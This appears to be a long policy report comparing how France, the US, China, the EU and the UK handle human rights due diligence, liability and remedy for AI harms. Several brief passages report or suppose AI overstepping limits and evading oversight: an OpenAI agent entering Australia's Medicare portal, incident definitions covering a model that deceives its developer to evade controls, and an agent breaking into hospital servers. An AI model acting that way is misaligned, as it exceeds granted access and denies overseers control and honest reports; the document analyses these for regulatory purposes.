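France enforces its 2017 law through the courts, without a regulator. A company's vigilance plan must contain a map of risks, regular checks on subsidiaries and suppliers, action against serious harm, an alert system set up in consultation with trade unions, and a way to track results. A union, campaign group or other party with a legal interest can send the company a formal notice. If the company does not comply within three months, a court in Paris can order it to do so and impose a penalty for each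 day of delay. Parliament had also wanted fines of up to €10 million, but the Constitutional Council struck them down because the law did not define the breach precisely enough.

An injured person can claim damages under the ordinary rules of fault, but must prove that the company's failure caused the loss. The best-known judgments up to 2025 came before claimants had to prove this.

| Company and subject | Date | Decision |
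|---|---|---|
| TotalEnergies, oil projects in Uganda and Tanzania | February 2023 | Claim inadmissible, because the demands had changed too much since the formal notice |
| La Poste, working conditions at subcontractors | December 2023, upheld in June 2025 | The postal company had to improve its plan |
| TotalEnergies, climate change; EDF, a wind farm in Mexico | June 2024 | Both claims could proceed |
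| A former Suez company, polluted water in Chile | June 2024 | Claim inadmissible, because the claimants had sued the wrong company in the group |

The campaigners in the Uganda case sent their notice in June 2019 and waited more than three and a half years to learn that the court would not consider the substance of their claim. In June 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal took a more flexible view and did not expect the notice and the claim to match word for word.

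The La Poste judgment is the most useful for AI. The court found the company's risk map too general to show which risks should come first. It ordered La Poste to draw up a more precise map, use it as the basis for checking subcontractors, and consult unions on the alert system. But it refused to prescribe particular measures, which it regarded as the company's decision. By the same reasoning, a court would probably reject an AI developer's risk map that listed only "models may show bias", but would probably also refuse to order a specific test for that bias.

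France's best-known AI developer, Mistral AI, had several hundred employees in 2025, far below the law's threshold of 5,000. The law does cover Teleperformance, a French outsourcing group whose work includes content moderation. In 2019, the union federation UNI and the legal group Sherpa sent Teleperformance a formal notice over workers' rights in its foreign call centres.

### Whether due diligence should be a defence

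Companies argue that if they did everything the law required and harm still occurred, a court should not hold them liable. Such a defence would also reward compliance, because without it a company that spends millions on assessments faces the same liability as one that spends nothing, except where the spending prevents harm.

Claimants' lawyers answer that making due diligence a complete defence turns the trial into an argument about paperwork. A person who lost a job or an income is harmed just as much when the developer's files are in order. The French evaluations suggest that courts also find it hard to judge from documents whether a process was serious.

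Under the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Under such a rule, a claimant or prosecutor does not have to reconstruct what happened inside the company. Australia may follow that model for AI, since the review's recommendations include options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). In November 2020, Swiss voters considered a civil version that would have made companies liable for harm by businesses they control abroad unless they proved that they had taken due care. It failed because most cantons rejected it, although a narrow majority of voters supported it.

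Whether due diligence should count as a defence can depend on the type of case. Good due diligence is a strong reason to reduce or waive a fine, because fines exist to punish bad conduct. It is a weaker reason to refuse compensation, because somebody has to bear the loss and the developer can insure against it more easily than a rejected job applicant can. If a legislature does want to allow the defence in civil cases, the company should have to prove that it carried out due diligence and acted on its findings.

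### What a harmed person has to prove

In most legal systems, a person who sues over negligence must prove that the defendant failed to take proper care, that this caused the harm, and that the harm is a kind the law compensates. AI makes each of these harder to prove. A job applicant rejected after an AI tool ranked them low sees only the rejection. The employer may not know how the tool works, and the developer may call its training data and test results trade secrets. Even with those records, an expert may not be able to tell why the model ranked the applicant low. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights found that existing ways to obtain remedy are "struggling to keep up" with the spread of AI.

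Discrimination law can help, because claimants may be able to rely on statistics instead of an explanation of a single decision. Derek Mobley, who says more than 100 employers rejected him, sued Workday, whose software screens job applicants. In July 2024 a federal court in California held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. In 2025 the court let the case proceed on behalf of older applicants as a group. The court did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

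The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but abandoned it in 2025. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the system's output. The EU's revised product liability directive, which governments must apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, has some similar rules and covers software, including AI. If a company refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

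That directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss. A person unfairly rejected by a ranking tool has suffered none of these. The EU's due diligence directive no longer fills this gap, since its 2026 revision left civil liability to national law.

The EU's highest court has narrowed the trade secrets objection. In February 2025 it ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. If the company claims trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides what she may see. Legislators elsewhere could adopt the same solution without exposing a developer's code to its competitors. This would be a smaller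 step than the UN Working Group's proposal to put the burden of proof on companies and public authorities.

### Complaints to the company

A complaint to the company costs less than a lawsuit. Principle 31 of the Guiding Principles sets eight criteria for such complaint processes. These can be applied to the form OpenAI has offered since 2023 for people to request that their personal data be removed from ChatGPT's answers.

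| Test | How OpenAI's form does |
|---|---|
| Legitimate | OpenAI judges complaints about its own product, though Europeans can go on to a data protection authority |
| Accessible | Free and online, but people must know what ChatGPT says about them and supply examples |
| Predictable | European law normally gives OpenAI a month to answer; elsewhere it depends on local law |
| Equitable | The person cannot see why the model produced the statement |
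| Transparent | Would need regular figures on requests, refusals and reasons |
| Compatible with rights | Can stop a false statement, but offers no compensation |
| A source of learning | Blocking one name does not correct whatever produced the error |
| Based on dialogue | Would need consultation with the people who use it; a web form alone does not provide that |

A 2024 complaint by the privacy group Noyb concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT had given wrongly. According to Noyb, OpenAI said it could block information about the person but could not correct the date. The form also covers only personal data in ChatGPT's answers, not decisions that customers make, so it is no use to someone whom an employer rejected with the help of an OpenAI model.

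### The Kenyan cases against Meta and its contractors

Content moderators in Nairobi have brought the most important cases so far about work that supports AI and online platforms. Daniel Motaung, who reviewed Facebook posts for the contractor Sama, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022, alleging exploitation, psychological injury and the suppression of a trade union. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it because it was a foreign company that did no business in Kenya. The employment court rejected that argument in February 2023.

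In March 2023, about 185 moderators brought a second case after Sama ended its moderation work and dismissed them. They alleged that the dismissals were unlawful and that Meta's next contractor, Majorel, had refused to hire them. In an interim ruling that June, the judge treated Meta as their principal employer, although Sama had signed their contracts. In December 2024, the claimants' lawyers disclosed medical reports in which a Kenyan psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 moderators. These diagnoses are much stronger evidence of illness than the surveys of data workers, though the psychiatrist examined people who were already suing.

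Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected Meta's objections in both cases on 20 September 2024. By then, Motaung had spent 28 months establishing only that a Kenyan court could hear the claim. The ruling still matters to data labellers, who are in a similar position because a local contractor employs them to do work that a foreign company designs.

A third case concerns people the product harmed. Abrham Meareg and others argue that Meta's ranking algorithm spread hatred during the war in Ethiopia, where his father was murdered in 2021 after hostile posts on Facebook. Kenya's High Court accepted jurisdiction in April 2025, partly because moderators in Nairobi had been responsible for reviewing posts from Ethiopia.

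Governments can also take such rights away. A 2024 Kenyan bill would make the outsourcing contractor, not its foreign client, responsible for workers' claims. Its supporters want to attract outsourcing jobs, and they share the fear of losing business that discourages home states from regulating developers.

### Complaints under the OECD guidelines

About 50 governments have agreed to promote the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, and each must run a national contact point that handles complaints. Since 2023 the guidelines have expressly covered the development, sale and use of technology. Complaints are free, require no lawyer, and can concern harm in countries that have not signed up. For example, a Kenyan data labeller could complain to the American contact point about a Californian developer. China has not signed up, so it has no contact point.

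A contact point offers mediation but cannot order a company to attend, disclose records or pay. The US contact point also does not rule on whether a company broke the guidelines.

Few complaints have concerned AI, and the clearest examples involve companies only indirectly connected to it. In 2020 the Society for Threatened Peoples, a campaign group, complained to the Swiss contact point about links between the bank UBS and Hikvision, a Chinese surveillance camera maker that campaigners connect with the repression of Uyghurs. The same year, trade unions complained to the French contact point about Teleperformance's treatment of call-centre workers during the pandemic. In 2021 the contact point recommended that the company strengthen its due diligence. A complaint about data labelling could use the same arguments.

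### One claim from start to finish

In this invented case, a shopkeeper in Mombasa uses a Kenyan bank that detects fraud with a system from California. The developer tested the system mainly on American customers, and it wrongly flags several relatives sharing one phone as a criminal ring. The bank freezes the shopkeeper's account for a month. She cannot pay her suppliers and loses 390,000 shillings (about 3,000 dollars).

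| Step | How the claim can fail | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning that AI was involved | The bank says only that it carried out "security checks" | A duty to tell people about automated decisions, which Kenya's data protection law already contains for fully automated ones |
| 2. Finding the developer | The bank's contract keeps the supplier's name secret | A public register |
| 3. Finding a court | The developer says it does no business in Kenya; a Californian court may say that Kenya is the better place | The Meta rulings in Kenya; a law that guarantees access to courts in the home state |
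| 4. Getting the evidence | The developer claims trade secrets, or has deleted the records | Disclosure to the judge; a duty to keep records |
| 5. Proving fault and cause | The developer blames the bank for setting the alarm too low, and the bank blames the developer | A presumption against whichever company withholds its records; joint liability |
| 6. Proving a loss the law recognises | Negligence law often excludes purely financial loss | A right to compensation in the due diligence law |
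| 7. Collecting the money | The developer has no assets in Kenya, and a Californian court refuses to enforce the judgment | Mutual recognition of judgments |

Suing only the bank would avoid steps 2 and 7 and much of step 3. She could also complain to Kenya's data protection commissioner, who is supposed to decide within 90 days. Either would probably be the best way to start. But the bank may be insolvent or protected by its terms of business, and a payment from the bank would not make the developer correct the system for anyone else.

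A claimant's chance of compensation falls with each step she has to clear. Suppose there are seven steps, and she has an 80 per cent chance of clearing each of them except obtaining evidence (40 per cent) and proving fault and cause (50 per cent). If the steps are independent, her chance of being paid is 0.8⁵ × 0.4 × 0.5, or about 7 per cent. If disclosure rules and a presumption of fault and cause raised those two figures to 80 per cent, her chance would roughly triple to 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent, with no change to the other steps.

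Cost could still stop her from suing. If lawyers and experts cost 60,000 dollars, a 7 per cent chance of winning 3,000 dollars is worth about 200 dollars to each claimant, so roughly 300 people with the same loss would have to sue together to justify the expense. With a 21 per cent chance, about 95 would be enough. A legislature that wants people abroad to use its law therefore has to allow group claims and let unions or campaign groups bring them.

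A European developer would not necessarily be easier to hold to account. The UN Working Group notes that the EU's AI Act lets companies export systems that it bans within the EU. If the shopkeeper's bank had bought one of these systems, the ban would not by itself have protected her.

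## How far the main home states have come

As of early December 2026, no law in force in the United States, China, the European Union or the United Kingdom specifically required AI companies to carry out human rights due diligence. All four had done more on incident reporting or model testing. The table compares them on five points from Türk's letter.

| | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
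|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | California's SB 53 (2025), in force since January 2026; no federal duty | Cybersecurity incident measures (2025), in force since November 2025; not specific to AI | AI Act (2024), in force for models with systemic risk since August 2025 | UK GDPR, in force since 2021; only for breaches of personal data |
| Verification of capabilities | Executive order of June 2026, in force; companies take part voluntarily | Generative AI measures (2023), in force since August 2023; mainly a check on content | AI Act; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 | None in law; the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement |
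| Mandatory human rights due diligence | None | None; ethics review measures (2023), in force since December 2023, cover a small part | Directive of 2024, revised in 2026; applies from July 2029 | None; the Modern Slavery Act (2015), in force, requires only a statement |
| Liability and remedy | Civil Rights Act (1964), in force, for discrimination at work; no federal AI liability law | Personal Information Protection Law (2021), in force since November 2021 | Product liability directive (2024), for products sold after 9 December 2026 | Equality Act (2010) and UK GDPR, both in force; no AI liability law |
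| Cooperation with other states | Signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024 | Global AI Governance Action Plan (July 2025); not binding | Signed the convention in September 2024; the Commission joined a 21-country statement in September 2026 | Signed the convention in September 2024; proposed the Manchester Compact in November 2026 |

### The United States

#### State laws

Most legally binding American rules on frontier models come from state governments. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank AEI.

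California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much in less than eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but does not apply until January 2027.

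These laws may not cover the incidents that worried Türk. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the privacy think tank FPF, compares the state laws with a federal draft of June 2026. Under the state laws, a critical safety incident generally involves either actual harm, such as death, injury or lost property, or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal injured nobody, so OpenAI may not have had to report the incident to California. The federal draft's definition did not require actual harm, but it left out deception.

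None of this gives an injured person a legal claim. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state legislators then shifted towards transparency and away from liability. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California carries out SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad, so other jurisdictions could also leave injured people without a claim.

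SB 53 also covers safety rather than human rights in general. It defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A tool that ranks job applicants unfairly will never reach that threshold. Separate California civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, address biased hiring. They apply to employers and their agents, and let a court consider whether the employer tested its software for bias. Applicants therefore have some protection, but the developer of the underlying model does not have to check for bias.

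#### Voluntary federal arrangements

The US federal government has relied on agreements with companies. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework for working with developers of "covered frontier models", according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Two months later, the White House said it would not publish its method for vetting models. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. People outside that group cannot tell what the government tests for, including whether it tests for discrimination.

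OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, made firmer promises in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines they agreed to in December. By 31 December each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee. The pledges are voluntary, and no date has been set for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet its pledge on auditing by hiring an auditor by 31 December, even if no audit has been completed.

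The government's testing centre, CAISSI, may also be losing its independence. It belongs to the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House also runs the voluntary accord and wants "all lawful uses" of AI for the armed forces.

#### The three proposals in Congress

The three main proposals of late 2026 would replace promises with legal requirements. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

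| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Beyer and Jacobs, Democrats, and Maloy, a Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block; no binding federal safety standards | Approval before any release | Binding standards, and power to block |
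| Other features | Least prescriptive of the three | Works as a licensing system | Liability, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Türk asked for on verification, since its evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally. It is also the least advanced, as its text is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Most of its measures, apart from emergency orders to halt a model, would start 18 months after it became law.

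The FRONTIER Act has changed a great deal since July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) names three sponsors from each party. The July version already let the government suspend a model, but it would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosure (FAI, *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*). Critics objected to the override, and in September the campaign group ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations asked the Senate for binding standards, compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could build on. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally backed it.

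None of the three proposals requires human rights due diligence, as Hashim and colleagues describe them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, reproduced in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets almost the same threshold for catastrophic risk as California does, so unfair hiring tools would fall below it too. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That covers an agent that breaks into a hospital's servers. Whether it covers a biased tool for ranking people is less clear, because the developer intended the ranking even if not the bias.

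Two other ideas come closer to parts of due diligence. Senators discussed a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Like due diligence, this would make a company justify its process before anyone was hurt. Replacing "catastrophic risks" with "severe harm to people's rights" would bring the duty much closer to Türk's request. A House Democrat also circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but any bill needs President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

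### China

China began to regulate AI products before ChatGPT existed. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, let users switch off personalised recommendations and forbid unreasonable price differences between customers. They also require delivery platforms to protect couriers' pay and rest when software assigns their work. These provisions protect people's rights, although the rules do not describe them that way.

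China's 2023 generative AI measures apply to services offered to the public in China. A developer whose model could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks for the assessment, including ethnic discrimination, invasion of privacy and incitement to overthrow the socialist system. In tests, a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should not answer, and at most 5 per cent of a sample it should answer.

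China requires testing by law, which the US federal government does not. But the test that can detect ethnic discrimination also penalises a model for discussing the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, so a developer has to restrict free expression to pass. China's measures also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, including models still in training.

Ethics review starts earlier, at the design stage, as Türk wants. Since December 2023, companies and universities that do ethically sensitive AI research have had to set up an ethics committee. For the riskiest projects, such as highly autonomous systems that could endanger safety or health, outside experts must review the committee's decision. But the committee usually belongs to the organisation it reviews, and it does not have to consult the people at risk or examine mines or data-labelling contractors.

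China's rules on remedy are stronger than its reputation suggests. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a company that harms someone by misusing personal data must pay compensation unless it proves that it was not at fault. The UN Working Group recommends this shift in the burden of proof, and American federal law has no general equivalent. But the shift covers only personal data. In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court applied the ordinary rule that the claimant must show fault, and dismissed a claim by a user whom a chatbot had given false information about a university.

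China's largest gap is in oversight of the state itself. In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, the Harvard philosopher Risse points out that Chinese data law restrains companies but leaves the state's own access to data without independent oversight. Police in Xinjiang have used AI to score Uyghurs for risk and decide whom to detain. A Chinese due diligence law that did not cover companies' sales to police would leave out the most serious documented harm.

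Chinese officials describe subsistence and development as the primary human rights. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for a "people-centred" approach and respect for national sovereignty. That position appeals to governments whose populations have little access to AI. It also gives China a reason to reject outside scrutiny of how it treats its own people.

### The United Kingdom

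Britain has one of the most experienced public testing bodies, the AI Security Institute, which opened in 2023. The institute has no legal power to demand a model for testing, so a developer can refuse or set conditions. In July 2024 the government promised legislation on the most powerful models, but had introduced no bill by December 2026. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended mandatory human rights due diligence in July 2025, in a report about forced labour in supply chains.

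On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all states to agree that humans must keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Two of these match Türk's requests, but the outline mentions neither due diligence nor remedy.

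After a parliamentary committee called for a British AI bill in September, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. Britain could already give its institute a legal right to test models from Google DeepMind's London headquarters, and doing so first would strengthen its negotiating position.

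### The race to the bottom

Burnham's caution follows from an incentive problem. Suppose two states are both home to frontier developers. A due diligence law would cost a state's developers $2 billion a year and prevent $4 billion in harm, split evenly between the two states because the products cross borders. If only one state passed the law, its developers would also lose $3 billion in business to developers in the other state. These figures are illustrative.

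| | B passes the law | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A passes the law | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 3, B gains 5 |
| A does not | A gains 5, B loses 3 | Neither gains |

State A is 3 billion better off without the law whatever state B does, and the same is true for B. So neither passes the law, although each would gain 2 billion if both did. Türk calls this a race to the bottom, but in AI most states have had few standards to lower and have so far failed to raise them.

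The American evidence is mixed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the federal government actively opposed state regulation because it feared it would discourage AI development. The paper also describes an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks. California, home to most of the leading American developers, passed SB 53, and the companies stayed. Publishing a framework, as SB 53 requires, is a light burden, so this does not prove that they would stay under a heavier one. But they have other reasons to stay, since staff, investors and data centres are hard to move. If a state would lose almost no business by regulating, it has much less need to wait for others.

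Developers feel a similar pressure. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* as asking the US government to support an international effort. A rule that bound all companies would help one that wants to slow down but fears falling behind its rivals.

### What could change the incentives

An agreement helps if it covers the states whose companies compete and each state can see whether the others comply. A rule in the countries that buy AI can also help, because it applies to every company that sells there.

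#### The statement by 21 countries

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries joined the European Commission in calling for control of frontier AI. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), they want companies to submit to mandatory tests before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise. They also want UN members to consider a new body to set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI passes agreed thresholds.

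Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore signed the statement. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not, so it does nothing directly about the rivalry between the two leading home states. The signatories matter more as customers than as home states. If they refused to admit untested models to their markets, American and Chinese developers would also have to test their models to sell there. As Stanciuc reports it, the statement does not make that commitment, and it refers to international law but not to human rights due diligence.

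#### The UN Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue is the only one of these forums open to every UN member. The General Assembly created it in August 2025. It met in Geneva in July 2026 and is next due to meet in New York in 2027. Countries that supply minerals or data labour can use it to question countries that host developers. It produces a summary of the discussion, but it cannot bind anyone or check compliance.

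In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI.

#### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention comes closest in substance to Türk's request. It requires parties to ensure that someone identifies, assesses, prevents and reduces risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout an AI system's life, and these steps make up most of the due diligence process. Countries outside Europe can join, and Canada and Japan signed in February 2025.

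The convention's weaknesses are its membership and scope. China has not signed it, and the United States signed under the Biden administration but has not ratified it. Parties can choose how far to cover private companies, so a government could join and place almost no obligations on frontier developers. A legislator could use the convention's text on risk management as a model and apply it to companies in full.

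#### The draft treaty on business and human rights

A treaty under negotiation at the UN would require states to make companies of all kinds carry out due diligence. The Human Rights Council started the process in 2014 by 20 votes to 14, with 13 abstentions. China voted in favour, while the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany voted against. China has therefore formally been the more willing of the two leading home states to support the treaty, though it has also tried to limit what the treaty would demand of governments.

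The negotiators held their eleventh annual session in October 2025 and still had no agreed text, so a government cannot base its plans on this treaty. But the draft article on prevention is useful to copy, because it covers a company's business partners as well as the company.

#### Rules for access to a market

Importing states can regulate foreign AI developers without the home state's consent. The EU's AI Act already binds foreign developers that sell in the EU. The United States also sets conditions on imported goods. Since June 2022 it has presumed that products from Xinjiang involve forced labour and blocked them unless the importer proves otherwise. Because it blocks goods such as aluminium on human rights grounds, it has little basis for calling the same principle illegitimate when another country applies it to an AI model.

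In the example above, suppose that importing states require due diligence from developers in both countries. The companies have already paid for half the work, so a law at home costs 1 billion instead of 2, and only half a billion in business can still move. If A legislates alone, it now gains half a billion (2 − 1 − 0.5). If B legislates too, A gains 3 billion with the law and 2.5 billion without it. A is therefore better off with the law whether or not B legislates, even without a treaty.

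Regulating foreign AI companies works best on finished products. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It returned within a month with clearer privacy information and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. When the same authority acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, Italians could still download the model's weights. Companies can also keep products out of a market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

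### The case that national rules are enough

States can prevent some of the harm without coordinating. A hiring tool used in Ohio harms people in Ohio, and a law there can apply to every seller, whether American or Chinese. Sellers lose no business to rivals, because the rivals have to meet the same standard. If all 4 billion dollars of prevented harm in the earlier example fell at home, a state would gain 2 billion from its law whatever other states did. Governments that cite foreign competition as a reason not to regulate hiring or welfare software have a weak argument.

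Unlike the Global Dialogue, national laws also have courts and inspectors to enforce them. And because so few countries host frontier developers, a single American law would cover most of the field. *Congress moves at tech pace* counts seven weeks between the June discussion draft and the FRONTIER Act's introduction, while negotiators have spent more than a decade on the treaty. However, passing a bill is harder than introducing one.

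The argument fails for harm that crosses borders. An American law protects people in Australia only if American officials choose to enforce it. No national law can stop a foreign developer from training a dangerous model or publishing its weights. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that the warnings from technology executives make international legal efforts urgent. Those efforts could concentrate on incidents, thresholds and open weights, where states can do least by acting alone.

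### Risse's three conditions

Risse offers a different explanation for the empty cells in the table. He argues that AI regulation serves human rights only where three conditions meet:

- Governance reach, meaning the practical ability to make and enforce rules over the main developers and deployers.
- Technological power, meaning that much of the frontier development, computing and data is within the regulator's jurisdiction.
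- Commitment to rights, built into institutions strongly enough to restrain both the state and the market.

Risse argues that China has technological power and strong governance but uses them for political control. The United States has technological power but weak governance. The EU has the firmest commitment to human rights but builds few frontier models, so it regulates systems made elsewhere. Risse calls this a trilemma, but he claims only that each jurisdiction meets at most two of the three conditions, and he accepts that one could in principle meet all three.

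The table supports him on China and on the EU's lead in legislation, but less on the EU's commitment. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI and its due diligence duties, and has exempted many companies from those duties. These changes had more to do with a lack of political will than with a shortage of European models.

His account of the United States accurately describes the federal government but fits California poorly. California can inspect and fine the companies in its territory, and it has both a frontier AI law and civil rights rules on hiring software. But the frontier law, which covers developers, addresses catastrophic risks, while the civil rights rules apply mostly to employers. The state could combine the two through an ordinary bill, unless Congress or a court blocked it.

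Risse also overstates the need for technological power. Italy had no such power over OpenAI in 2023 but still got it to make changes that protected people's privacy. He acknowledges that access to a market gives a regulator influence, mainly where the regulated activity is visible and the company wants to stay. Visibility matters most before release, when only the home state can send in an inspector. An importing state can protect job applicants from a finished tool, but it depends on the home state to find out what happened during training.

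One of Risse's premises is that all three jurisdictions have ratified the human rights framework, but the United States and China have each ratified only one of the two main covenants.

His practical proposals are modest. He still thinks a moratorium on frontier development would be sensible, but calls it a wish without a theory of how to achieve it. He would start with mandatory incident reports modelled on those in aviation, a ban on exporting AI for mass surveillance, a ban on fully autonomous decisions to kill, and a fund to help poorer countries govern AI. The 21 countries also want to share incident reports and expertise. The two bans would be much harder to agree on because they restrict what governments themselves do.

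### Whether human rights are the right frame for agreement with China

China treats criticism of its human rights record as interference, so a negotiator who starts with Xinjiang may never get to discuss model testing. Narrower language has worked, as in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. China's non-binding AI safety framework of September 2025 also lists loss of control among the dangers. The current American government has left the Human Rights Council, so a rights agenda could lose both leading home states.

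But China has accepted human rights language on AI before. In 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, which lists the protection of human rights among the issues to address. In March 2024 it co-sponsored an American resolution in the UN General Assembly that called for respect for human rights throughout the life of AI systems. Neither text is binding, which made agreement easier. But China is bound by the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, so questions about data labellers' health or couriers' hours concern duties it has already accepted.

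A safety agreement that left out rights could also do damage, because each government could cite it to justify mass surveillance of AI users.

The United States and China could therefore negotiate in technical terms about incidents, testing and loss of control, and include a clause stating that nothing in the agreement reduces either party's human rights obligations or justifies surveillance. National laws and the rules of importing states would require due diligence, and these do not need China's agreement. A Chinese developer that wanted to sell a hiring tool in Europe would have to check it for bias even if its government objected to the language of rights.
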